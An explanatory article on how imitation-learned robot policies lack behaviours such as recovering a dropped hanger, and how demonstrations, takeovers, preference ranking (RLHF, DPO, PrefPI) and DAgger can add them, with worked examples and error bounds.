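# Adding missing behaviours to imitation policies through human interventions and corrective demonstrations

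## What does it mean for an imitation policy to lack a behaviour?

Imitation learning programs a machine by example. A person performs a task, often by steering a robot arm remotely or driving a car, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. A learning algorithm then fits a model that reproduces those actions. The resulting machine may lack a behaviour its users need. It may hang up shirts but leave a dropped hanger on the table, or keep to its lane but fail to yield to a pedestrian. People can add such behaviours by taking control while the machine runs, or by demonstrating the right action at the point where it fails. People can also give feedback with less effort by watching two attempts and picking the better one, but whether this can add new behaviours is disputed.

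Engineers use demonstrations instead of programming because experts can show a task even when they could not write the program for it, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. One of their early examples is ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project that used a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to turn camera images into driving commands. Today's robot models have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, but many still learn by imitating demonstrations.

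### Policies and behaviour cloning

A policy is a model that maps an agent's observations to actions. For a robot arm, the observation, o, might be a few camera images and the joint positions, and the action, a, might be a set of motor commands. The simplest way to get a policy from recordings is behaviour cloning, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) treat as ordinary supervised learning in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. This means collecting pairs of observations and expert actions, then training a model to minimise a loss that measures how far its actions are from the expert's. For a policy π that assigns probabilities to actions, the usual loss is the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs, which falls as the policy assigns more probability to the expert's actions.

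The training loss is averaged only over recorded observations. If no recording shows a hanger lying on the table, no term in the loss depends on what the policy does in that situation. The policy will still output some action when a hanger falls, because a neural network returns an output for any image, but training has not directly constrained which action.

Recordings of the same task also differ. One operator pushes the hanger into the right side of the collar first, and another starts on the left. A policy that outputs a single action and trains on squared error will tend towards the average of the two, which may be useless. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a cup that people grasp by the handle or by the rim, where the average of the two is not a usable grasp. Generative policies address this by sampling an action from a learned distribution. In diffusion and flow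 matching, the two common techniques, the policy starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a motion, so different noise can lead to different ways of doing the task, called modes. *Physical AI* cautions that this training does not guarantee that the policy will reproduce every mode in the demonstrations.

A sampling policy's effective support is the set of behaviours it produces with more than some small chosen probability, say once in a thousand rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the policy from start to end. This is a more useful notion than strict impossibility, which rarely makes sense for a sampling policy.

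Many of the policies below are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines these as systems that take images and a natural-language instruction as input and directly generate control commands, which excludes models that only choose among ready-made skills. A VLA gets most of its initial parameters from a model already trained on images and text. Most recent VLAs for manipulation output a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk, instead of one action at a time. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this reduces the build-up of errors.

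### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose the shirt-hanging robot closes its gripper a few millimetres off centre, so the hanger sits at a tilt that appears in none of the recordings. The policy's next command is slightly worse as a result, the tilt grows, and the hanger slips out. The camera now shows an empty gripper and a hanger on the table, but the arm may well carry on towards the collar.

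Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the observations a policy encounters in use follow a different distribution from those it trained on. The problem is worse in robotics than in tasks such as photo classification because the policy's own actions produce its next observations. Each error makes the policy more likely to reach an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to err again. The bounds published with DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which an expert labels the states the policy reaches, quantify this effect.

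*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several causes of the initial error: a network too small to copy the expert, too few recordings, randomness in the environment, noisy sensors, control delays, and demonstrators who hesitate or overshoot. Some of these remain even if the policy matches the expert on every recorded frame, so fitting the recordings more closely will not remove the problem.

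*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well policies do once something has gone wrong. LIBERO is a set of simulated table-top tasks on which the best models now succeed almost every time. Liu and colleagues collected 2,178 situations in which models had failed on their own but a robot could still finish the task, and restarted policies from there. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, completed 94.5% to 98.4% of tasks from the normal starting positions, depending on the task suite, but only 15.6% to 32.6% from the failure states. Some drop is expected, because models had already failed in these situations, but this one is very large. On the largest suite, average success across the models fell from 26.2% before the failure to 0.3% after it. Liu and colleagues suspect that repeated failed attempts push the scene further from anything in the training data.

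### Absent, rare and unlinked behaviours

When people say that a policy "can't" recover from a dropped hanger, they may mean different things. The behaviour may be absent from the training data. It may be in the data, but so rare or so tied to certain starting states that the policy almost never produces it. Or it may be unlinked, meaning that the policy can produce the motion but not in response to the state that calls for it. In all three cases, an observer sees only that the hanger stays on the table.

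A missing behaviour is easiest to understand when the demonstrations never showed it. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) reports an example from simulated manipulation. The remaining failures commonly followed a dropped object, a drawer pushed closed, or a skill started outside its training conditions. The demonstrations contained no recoveries, and the system had no skill for going back to a lost object.

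Such gaps are common because of how people record demonstrations. An operator demonstrating shirt hanging tries not to drop the hanger. In *RaC*, a study of how to collect better intervention data, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this bias towards clean successes explains why imitation performance levels off. They give the example of an earlier shirt-hanging system that trained on more than 5,000 demonstrations and still succeeded only about 75% of the time. That figure alone doesn't establish the cause, because threading a hanger through a soft collar is also hard, but collecting more clean recordings would add few examples of dropped hangers.

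Hu and colleagues also examined ordinary recordings and found the behaviour to be rare but not absent. They distinguish recovery, which returns the robot from a failing state to a familiar earlier one, from correction, which moves the task forward from wherever the robot is. If a hanger snags in a collar, pulling it back out to try again is a recovery, while working it through from the snagged position is a correction. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large dataset of people operating robot arms remotely in everyday settings, 3.68% of episodes contained at least one recovery and 16.58% at least one correction. The recovery figure covers every kind of recovery, so any particular one, such as retrieving a hanger from a table, must be rarer.

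A behaviour that is rare in the training data can also be rare in the policy. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) counted how often four policies on a low-cost arm recovered from their own mistakes without help. The VLA π0.5 recovered in 30.77% of the opportunities, Wall-X in 20.51%, ACT in 6.45%, and even SmolVLA, the weakest, in 3.23%. Pretraining on broad data may explain some of the spread. However, Hu and colleagues thought it unclear in 2025 whether recovery emerges systematically in VLAs, and results from one arm do not settle the question.

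An observer also cannot easily tell a rare behaviour from a missing one. If the shirt-hanging robot retrieves its hanger after one drop in a thousand, a person who watches a hundred drops has less than a 10% chance of seeing a retrieval.

A behaviour that is common in the data can still fail to appear where people need it if every recording of it starts in much the same way. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) tested this by running 64 ordered pairs of skills, ten times each, on π0.5 with its parameters frozen. After the first skill, the arm's pose, the camera view and the positions of objects had changed. The policy often repeated its usual sweep and ran into whatever the previous task had left in the way. When the experimenters replayed identical handovers and varied these factors separately, physical collision mattered more than the change in the image. For the shirt robot, the equivalent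 would be a policy that reliably takes a hanger off the rack but fumbles the same hanger when it lies flat on the table.

Unlinked behaviour is the most surprising case, and Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it best in *Same Scene, Different Task*. They trained π0.5 on a real arm to put coloured cubes on coloured plates, with 20 recordings for each of the four pairings in which the colours matched. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on those pairings, but in only 9 of 60 on the twelve mixed pairings, which use the same picks and placements. In one trial, the robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate, but it picked up the blue cube and put it on the blue plate.

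Yang and colleagues attribute this to a "vision shortcut". In the recordings, a blue cube in the gripper always meant that the blue plate came next, so the policy could fit the data from the image alone and largely ignore the instruction. They then changed only the training method, so that the same recordings also taught the policy to respond to new combinations. Success on the mixed pairings rose from 9 to 43 of 60. Most of the missing ability was therefore already in the data, but the policy had not learned to use it in the new combinations. The experiment tested instructions, not slips, so it applies to the dropped hanger only by analogy. The analogous robot would have been trained on recordings of tidying up, in which it picks hangers off a table, but after a drop it would still reach for the collar empty-handed because it is in the middle of hanging a shirt.

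Real failures probably mix these causes. Liu and colleagues sorted their failure states into four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the object has not moved and the robot only needs to try the same grasp again. OpenVLA-OFT finished the task from these states between 39.4% and 56.9% of the time. At the hardest level, the robot must first clear an obstruction, and the rate was between 0% and 8.6%. A policy that completes nearly every task from a normal start can grasp, so a failure to retry looks like a missing link between the failure state and a motion the policy can already perform. The demonstrations may never have contained the motion needed to clear an obstruction. This reading is tentative, partly because an AI model assigned the levels. However, it is consistent with another result, that recovery improved without new data when policies executed shorter chunks and so received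 new images more often.

A developer can tell these cases apart with some work. Searching the recordings for dropped hangers shows whether they contain any examples. Placing a hanger on the table and telling the robot to pick it up tests whether the motion works from that state. If it does, but the robot still ignores a hanger it drops halfway through hanging a shirt, the policy lacks the link between dropping a hanger and picking it up.

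### What a person can supply

Once someone has noticed the gap, there are three main kinds of input that a person can give.

A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task as an example to imitate. To fill the gap in the running example, an operator could set a hanger on the table, take the controls and pick it up. The recording pairs each observation with the action a competent person took there. It doesn't show whether the policy needed the help, and a staged failure may not look like a real one. Hu and colleagues point out that a policy's mistakes depend on the policy, so a person staging them in advance may stage the wrong ones.

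In an intervention, or takeover, a person takes control from the running policy. For example, the operator sees the hanger fall and steps in. This also yields actions paired with observations, but it adds the operator's judgement that the policy needed a person to take over at that moment, and it starts from a state the policy reached itself. To preserve this information, the system has to record who was in control at each moment. *Physical AI* recommends separate labels for the periods before, during and after the takeover, so that later training does not attribute the person's actions to the policy.

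Preference feedback is a person's judgement of which of two or more behaviours is better. The person watches two clips of the robot and chooses one. This requires no skill at the controls, but the choice only ranks the clips, which conveys at most one bit. The two-armed robot that Hu and colleagues used takes 14 numbers per action and 60 actions per second, so one second of takeover records 840 numbers. Successive actions are similar, so these numbers are far from independent, but they do specify a motion. A preference can only refer to motions already in the clips, so if the hanger stays on the table in both, the person is choosing between two failures.

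## Can preference feedback add a behaviour the policy never shows?

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used rankings of a robot's own attempts to make it lift a cube almost twice as high as before. This result is a reason to test the claim that ranking can never add a behaviour, only make a policy do some of what it already does more often. The claim seems plausible when a person can only choose between failures, and the mathematics of preference training seems to support it.

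### From comparisons to a new policy

Preference training usually starts from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every rollout τ has a hidden reward r(τ), and that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, each rollout has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the rollout with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the predictions.

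In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first fits a reward model to the comparisons. The loss is the average of −log σ(r(τ_w) − r(τ_l)), where τ_w is the clip the person preferred and τ_l the one they rejected. The developer then trains the policy to earn a high reward. A policy that chased this reward without limit would soon exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the pretrained policy that fine-tuning starts from:

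J(π) = E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term is the average of log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) over the new policy's own rollouts, and β sets the price of moving away. The policy with the highest possible J is

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* back into the objective, which gives J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

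The argument against ranking is that this formula multiplies each behaviour's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends on its reward, so a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. The KL penalty also rules out new behaviours, because it becomes infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a behaviour that the reference policy never produces.

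Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + β log Z. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z and leaves a loss that applies to the policy directly:

−log σ(β · [log(π(τ_w)/π_ref(τ_w)) − log(π(τ_l)/π_ref(τ_l))])

Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred clip relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives the same loss for driving policies. It notes that several trajectories are feasible in many traffic situations, and the question is which is most appropriate. Ranking suits that question well. The survey also warns that the improvement may be small if the compared trajectories do not expose a meaningful trade-off. The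 policy generates both trajectories itself, unless the preferred one comes from a human takeover, as in some driving methods.

These formulas treat a whole rollout as a single choice. This is accurate for text, where the model alone determines what comes next, but it is an idealisation for a robot, because the rollout also depends on events the policy does not control, such as how a dropped hanger bounces.

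### How often a rare behaviour appears

In practice, a missing behaviour is more likely to be very rare than impossible. Suppose the shirt-hanging robot retrieves a dropped hanger with probability 0.0001. The chance of seeing at least one retrieval in 50 rollouts is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5%. A 95% chance of seeing one would require about 30,000 rollouts, which at 20 seconds each would take roughly a week of continuous running.

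Under the formula, raising such a behaviour's probability to one half means changing its odds from 1:9,999 to 1:1, so exp(Δr/β) must equal 9,999. If everything else the policy does earns the same reward, the behaviour needs a reward advantage Δr of about 9.2β. With β = 0.1, that is a gap of 0.92, at which people would pick the retrieval about 72% of the time. A mild preference would therefore be enough to make a one-in-ten-thousand behaviour common. However, nobody can express this preference until a retrieval appears in a clip.

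*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) makes this precise for language models. It uses a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's. In the hanger example it is 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000. Informally, this is how many samples it takes before a good one appears by chance. In the worst case, online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy during training, needs at least on the order of that many labels, unless exp(R_max/β) is smaller, where R_max is the largest possible reward.

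Algorithms that deliberately seek out informative responses can need far fewer labels from a person. Foster and colleagues describe one whose label requirement does not depend on coverage. However, they also prove that any algorithm in their framework is subject to the same lower bound as before on how many times it must sample from the model. On a robot, this sampling is slow too, because a person usually has to see a motion carried out before judging it.

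*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a simpler method, which draws N responses and keeps the best. It proves that this method succeeds if and only if the model already gives enough probability to good responses. It also shows how imitation can give a behaviour a probability of exactly zero. If a behaviour appears in one of every 200 recordings on average and a developer collects 100, there is about a 61% chance that none of them contains it. A model that simply matches the observed frequency would then set the behaviour's probability to zero.

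### Why probability can still move to unseen actions

The optimum is what perfect training would produce, but a real developer has a limited number of comparisons and a neural network that cannot adjust one behaviour without affecting others. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *The Importance of Online Data* that preference training can raise the probability of responses that the data do not cover.

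Their proof uses a case with three responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose DPO estimates the rewards of those two slightly too low, so that together they get 97% of the probability instead of 100%. The remaining 3% goes to the third response, which appears in no comparison. Under the original objective, this policy's penalty is infinite, because the reference policy never produces that response. DPO's loss does not reflect this penalty because it is computed only on recorded pairs. RLHF samples from the current policy during training, so its penalty applies to whatever the policy produces. Song and colleagues show that, with bounded rewards, this keeps the KL term below a fixed limit. RLHF is therefore better than DPO at keeping a response's probability at zero when the reference policy never produces it.

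Whether the leaked probability helps depends on what the unseen behaviours share with the seen ones. In one synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues described each of 100 responses by 16 numerical features and made the hidden reward a weighted sum of those features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among only the first 50 responses. The best response was not one of those 50, yet both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised its probability, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. The comparisons had shown which features raised the reward, and the best response had the most of those features.

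In the second experiment, the 500 responses shared no features, and the comparisons covered only half of them. DPO still raised the average probability of the other half. This time the comparisons gave no information about which of those responses were good, and their rewards could be arbitrarily bad. For the shirt robot, lifting the arm higher resembles the first experiment, because clips at different heights can show that higher is better. Retrieving a hanger looks more like the second, because clips of an arm reaching for the collar in slightly different ways give little information about which of many other motions would pick something up off the table.

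Developers of robot policies have often treated actions unlike any in the training data as a fault to suppress. To prevent such actions, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, replaced the usual penalty with KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's behaviour instead of the new policy's. In practice, this means continuing behaviour cloning on the original dataset while the policy learns from preferences. The penalty penalises a policy for dropping old behaviours and does not forbid new ones, but Shan and colleagues found that it prevented unfamiliar actions better than the usual version.

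### The agent that could not learn to go right

A behaviour can be common overall and still be missing in the situations where it is needed. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, had this problem with an agent for *Bleeding Edge*, a team-based Xbox game. Players start a match at one of four nearby spawn points on a small island and cross it to one of three jumppads, which launch them to different parts of the main island. A good player crosses in about ten seconds. Jelley and colleagues wanted the agent to always use one particular pad.

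Jelley and colleagues began with a 103-million-parameter policy trained by behaviour cloning on 9,875 hours of human play. It saw only the screen and controlled the game through the buttons and joysticks. In 1,000 test episodes, it reached one of the three jumppads 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as human players do. An agent pressing buttons at random never reached any of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each jumppad. The fine-tuned policy reached a jumppad 89% of the time and spread its choices more evenly.

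The next stage used preferences, which came from a rule instead of a human judge. The rule ranked rollouts that reached the chosen pad above those that reached another pad, and those above rollouts that reached none. It broke ties in favour of shorter runs. A reward model trained on about 100 of these comparisons agreed with the rule more than 90% of the time. The agent then trained on this model's rewards for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play.

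The agent learned to reach the left pad consistently when that was the target, but success stalled at around 40% when the target was the right pad, even though the two tasks look equally hard. The fine-tuned agent's earlier rollouts explained the difference. Its successful runs to the left pad had started fairly evenly from all four spawn points, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad had started from the spawns on the right-hand side.

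Half of all episodes start on the right. In those episodes, the agent almost never reached the right pad, so training had almost no successes to reinforce. An agent that succeeded only from the left-hand spawns could reach at most 50%, which is consistent with the stall at 40%. Running to the right pad was an unlinked behaviour in the same sense as for the hanger, because the agent could do it but almost never did when it started on the right.

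Jelley and colleagues fixed this by adding a round of imitation, which they call preference fine-tuning. They used the reward model to score 1,000 existing rollouts, trained the agent to imitate the top 20%, and only then started reinforcement learning. With no new human demonstrations and the same number of practice episodes as before, the agent learned to reach the right-hand pad reliably. The 200 selected rollouts can have contained very few runs from the right-hand spawns, so the network probably carried over much of what it learned from the left-hand ones.

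The gap seems to have come from the fine-tuning. When Jelley and colleagues skipped fine-tuning on the 300 recordings and applied the rewards to the original policy, it learned left and right more symmetrically, though more slowly and with lower final success. The clean recordings had made the agent competent but removed variety it later needed. The imbalance could also mislead a reward model. One version took a random projection of the image as input instead of the agent's own features, and its accuracy for the right pad fell to about 20% as it trained on more comparisons. Jelley and colleagues suspect it had learned to prefer short runs from the bottom-left spawn, where 84% of the successful right-pad runs began.

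This experiment used a single game and noiseless synthetic preferences, but the mechanism is general. Rewards can strengthen a behaviour if the policy sometimes produces it when it is needed. RECAP, a reinforcement learning method for robots, even removed a failure without human interventions. The jumppad agent had too few successes from the right-hand spawns for rewards to begin strengthening the behaviour.

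### PrefPI: ranking in repeated rounds

Rho and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to move a policy beyond its effective support using only rankings of its own rollouts. Their idea was to build on small improvements. A person can't rank a behaviour the policy never shows, but they can pick the attempts that come closest to it, and the next policy may come closer still.

In each round of PrefPI, the current policy generates N rollouts and the user selects the m they like best. A single network then trains two branches, a preferred branch that learns from the selected rollouts and a general branch that learns from all successful rollouts gathered so far. An extra marker in the instruction switches between the branches. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between them to produce the policy for the next round.

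The derivation shows what selection tells the policy. Suppose the user judges rollouts by some hidden utility U, and let F(u) be the share of current rollouts with utility u or less. A rollout with utility u makes the top m if no more than m − 1 of the other N − 1 rollouts beat it. The probability of this is

g(u) = Σ C(N−1, j) · (1 − F(u))^j · F(u)^(N−1−j), summed over j from 0 to m − 1,

where C(N−1, j) counts the ways of choosing which j rollouts are better. This probability never falls as u rises, so selection preserves the user's ordering without anyone having to put a number on utility. By Bayes' rule, the selected rollouts follow the distribution p⁺(τ) = p(τ) · g(U(τ))/ρ, where p is the current policy's distribution and ρ = m/N is the share selected. When the user selects 40%, even an outstanding rollout is at most 2.5 times as common among the selected as it was before.

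Guidance amplifies this effect. In idealised form, it produces the distribution

p_w(τ) ∝ p(τ) · (p⁺(τ)/p(τ))^w ∝ p(τ) · g(U(τ))^w.

With w = 0 the policy is unchanged, and with w = 1 it reproduces the selected rollouts. Rho and colleagues used w = 5 on π0.5, the VLA they adapted. They prove that raising w never lowers the expected value of the utility U. Its rate of change equals the covariance between U and log g(U), which cannot be negative because g never falls as U rises.

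Like the KL-regularised optimum, this formula multiplies a behaviour's old probability by a factor for how good the behaviour is. In theory, then, a behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero here too. The derivation guarantees improvement, but it does not explain how the policy could begin to produce behaviours it has never shown.

The way the network applies guidance probably explains this. At each step in generating a motion, it takes the general branch's output and adds five times the difference between the two branches. If lifting heights followed a bell curve centred on 10 cm for the general branch and 11 cm for the other, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the guided policy would centre on 15 cm. Neither branch alone would be likely to reach that height in a thousand rollouts. This does not break the formula's rule, because a bell curve never quite reaches zero,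 but it turns a small preference among ordinary attempts into a large step in the same direction.

### What PrefPI achieved and what it cost

A real WidowX arm had to pick up a cube and place it on a plate, and the user preferred that it lift the cube higher on the way. After three rounds of 50 rollouts each, the average maximum height rose from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. Three more rounds raised it only to 20.4 cm. In separate runs, 150 ranked rollouts cut the average completion time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, and a preference for throwing the cube increased the throwing distance about 4.5 times. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

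Without further training, π0.5 had a 0% success rate on the cube task, so Rho and colleagues had to fine-tune it on 100 demonstrations before ranking began.

The effects were also large in simulation. Within 320 rollouts, the policy lifted a bowl 65.1% higher, and within 200 it pushed a plate 106% farther in the preferred direction. The new trajectories hardly overlapped with those of the initial policy. The success rate mostly stayed above 90% in the early rounds, which produced roughly half of the total change, but it fell by 20 to 30 percentage points when steering became more aggressive.

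Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with four other methods on simulated tasks, using the same number of labels for each. Iterative filtered behaviour cloning, which imitates the selected rollouts in every round but does not use guidance, barely changed the policy. DSRL, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the random noise that a diffusion policy starts from, did little better. DPO shifted the policy consistently, but less than PrefPI did, and only after the experimenters had stabilised it. Without stabilisation, DPO tended to lower its loss by making the policy worse at reproducing the rejected rollouts, without making it better at reproducing the preferred ones.

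The fourth method, FDPP, trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. It did worse than PrefPI on two of the three tasks. On the third, in which the arm should take a wide detour before lifting an object, FDPP achieved a larger detour and a higher success rate, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. FDPP used about twice as many rollouts as the other methods, so the comparison was not equal in robot time. Still, the result means that guidance is not the only way to move a policy beyond the behaviour it first shows.

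Guidance offered little advantage when the preferred behaviour was already common. When the starting policies succeeded about half the time and success was the only preference, cloning the selected rollouts slightly outperformed PrefPI on two of three tasks. This fits the jumppad repair, where imitating the best fifth of existing rollouts was enough for reinforcement learning to start making progress.

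PrefPI did so badly on the detour before lifting because the initial policy for that task almost always moved the same way. Over 250 rollouts, its detour averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm, about 1% of the average. The standard deviation was 6.8% of the average on the simulated π0.5 detour task and 27.2% on the real one. If all the clips look alike, the selected ones hardly differ from the rest, so guidance has little to amplify.

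Rho and colleagues trained two versions of π0.5 on 100 synthetic demonstrations each. The bowl's height averaged 15 cm in both sets, but ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and only from 14 to 16 cm in the other. PrefPI raised the first policy's carrying height to about 24 cm, with more than 85% success. The second policy reached only about 20 cm, and its success rate dropped to around 50%. The variety in the demonstrations affected how far ranking could raise the bowl, even though no demonstration in either set came close to the final height.

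### Stretching a motion versus supplying a skill

PrefPI's results refute the strong form of the claim. People, or a score standing in for them, ranked only what the policy did, and the policy ended up doing things it had not done before. The simulated results are the clearest evidence, because a 65% increase is more than nine times the initial standard deviation of 6.8%, and ordinary sampling would essentially never have produced it. The real-robot result is less extreme than it looks. With a relative standard deviation of 27.2%, a lift of 19.8 cm is about three standard deviations above the starting average. If the heights followed a bell curve, roughly one rollout in a thousand would have been that high, giving about a 4% chance of seeing one in the first batch of 50.

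All the preferences that Rho and colleagues tested were for more of a quantity that already varies between rollouts. The cube can go a little higher or the arm can move a little faster, and every intermediate version still completes the task. Even throwing, which looks the most like a new skill, can develop gradually from what the initial policy did, because that policy already released the cube near the plate.

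Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theory that helps explain why repeated rounds work in such cases. They analyse online DPO in a simplified setting where a policy's preferences depend on a fixed set of features. They measure coverage by whether the policy's samples vary enough along the features that matter, which can be a much weaker requirement than having already sampled the target behaviour. If batches are large enough, each round improves the policy's coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of comparisons needed to bring the error below ε then grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for a method that samples only from the initial policy. However, if the initial policy hardly varies along the relevant feature, the first batch has to be enormous for the guarantee to hold. The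 theory does not cover PrefPI, but it is consistent with the experiment on varied and uniform demonstrations.

The dropped hanger is harder because no series of small changes, each improving the result, leads from an arm that carries on to the collar to one that picks a hanger off the table. A user could try to create such a series by preferring rollouts in which the gripper strays nearer the table. This might work if the arm's path varied enough, but the user would have to invent the intermediate goals and spend many rounds rewarding a robot that wanders around and still fails. The final steps, closing the gripper on the hanger and going back to the shirt, would also have to appear by chance.

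PrefPI in its published form could not start if every dropped hanger led to a failure. In its π0.5 experiments, it ranked only successful rollouts, and its general branch also trained only on successful rollouts, so both sets would be empty. The same problem arose in the cube task, where the success rate was 0% and there was nothing to rank, so Rho and colleagues supplied demonstrations. The 100 demonstrations taught the policy to pick up and place a cube, and the 150 ranked rollouts changed how high the arm carried it.

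An unlinked behaviour falls between these cases. If the shirt robot can pick up a hanger when told to, it may occasionally do so after a drop, and ranking can then select those attempts. The jumppad study is encouraging because a single round of selection and imitation, followed by reinforcement learning, extended a known motion to starting points where it had been very rare. But that study could draw on hundreds of successful runs to the same pad and thousands of practice episodes that were easy to collect.

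### The parallel dispute about language models

Researchers also disagree about whether language models gain new abilities from reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, did add new reasoning patterns. Several later results on small open models point the same way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models of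 up to 32 billion parameters with the models they came from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and being right more consistently, while solving problems that the earlier model had always got wrong added at most 2.1 percentage points. However, Yang also cites work reporting that prolonged training does expand the set of solvable problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer a possible explanation for these conflicting results. If every attempt at a problem fails, all attempts earn the same reward, and the common algorithm they studied then makes no update from that reward. Cai and colleagues therefore trained models on 20 worked solutions to problems near the edge of their ability before each round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems that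 the models could solve within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by 0.5 points.

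## How does DAgger teach a policy what to do after its own mistakes?

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, an algorithm for policies that act step by step. An expert looks at the states the policy reaches by itself, including those that follow a mistake, and gives the right action for each. These labels come from outside the model, which is also why the worked solutions that Cai and colleagues added between rounds of reinforcement learning helped.

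### The algorithm

Each round of DAgger has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a few episodes of T steps each and record every state it visits.
2. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
3. Add these pairs of states and actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

In the first round, the expert usually acts alone, so the first trained policy is an ordinary behaviour-cloned one. In later rounds of the simplest version, the expert's chosen actions serve only as training targets. The robot carries out the policy's own action even when it is wrong, so the run continues into the situations its mistakes lead to. After N rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

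In a more general version, the expert chooses the action at each step of round i with probability β_i, and the policy chooses it otherwise. With β_i = 0.5^(i−1), the expert chooses every action in the first round, about half in the second and a quarter in the third. Relying on the expert early helps because early policies make many mistakes and can fill the dataset with states that later policies never visit. The theory only requires the average of the β_i to approach zero.

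Suppose the shirt-hanging robot drops its hanger and carries on to the collar. The expert labels every frame after the drop with the same action, lowering the arm towards the table. The retrained policy may then reach down after a drop but fumble the grasp, because the earlier policy never got close to a fallen hanger and so the training data has no labels for that state. The retrained policy does get close, so the expert can label those frames in the next round. The policy can learn the recovery over several rounds in this way, as each version reaches the states where it needs the next labels.

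### Two bounds on the cost of mistakes

Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps. The expert's policy is π*. If a behaviour-cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The policy has at most a Tε chance of ever leaving the expert's path. A run that leaves the path has a total cost of at most T, and multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

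The bound for DAgger depends on how much damage one mistake does if the expert handles everything afterwards. Let Q(s, a) be the total cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert act until the end of the run. The number u is an upper limit on Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)), the extra cost of taking a instead of the expert's action. If a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the policy itself visits, then

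J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

To see why, suppose the policy acts for t steps and then hands over to the expert. The only difference from handing over one step earlier is who acts at step t, so the later handover adds at most u times the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at that step. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives at most uTε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the first bound allows an excess cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is the most a 100-step run can cost, so the bound guarantees nothing. The second bound allows u × 100 × 0.01 = u. If recovering from a dropped hanger adds the equivalent of five bad steps to the expert's cost, the excess is at most 5. If the hanger falls behind a cabinet where the arm cannot reach it, u may be close to 100, and the second bound is then little better than the first.

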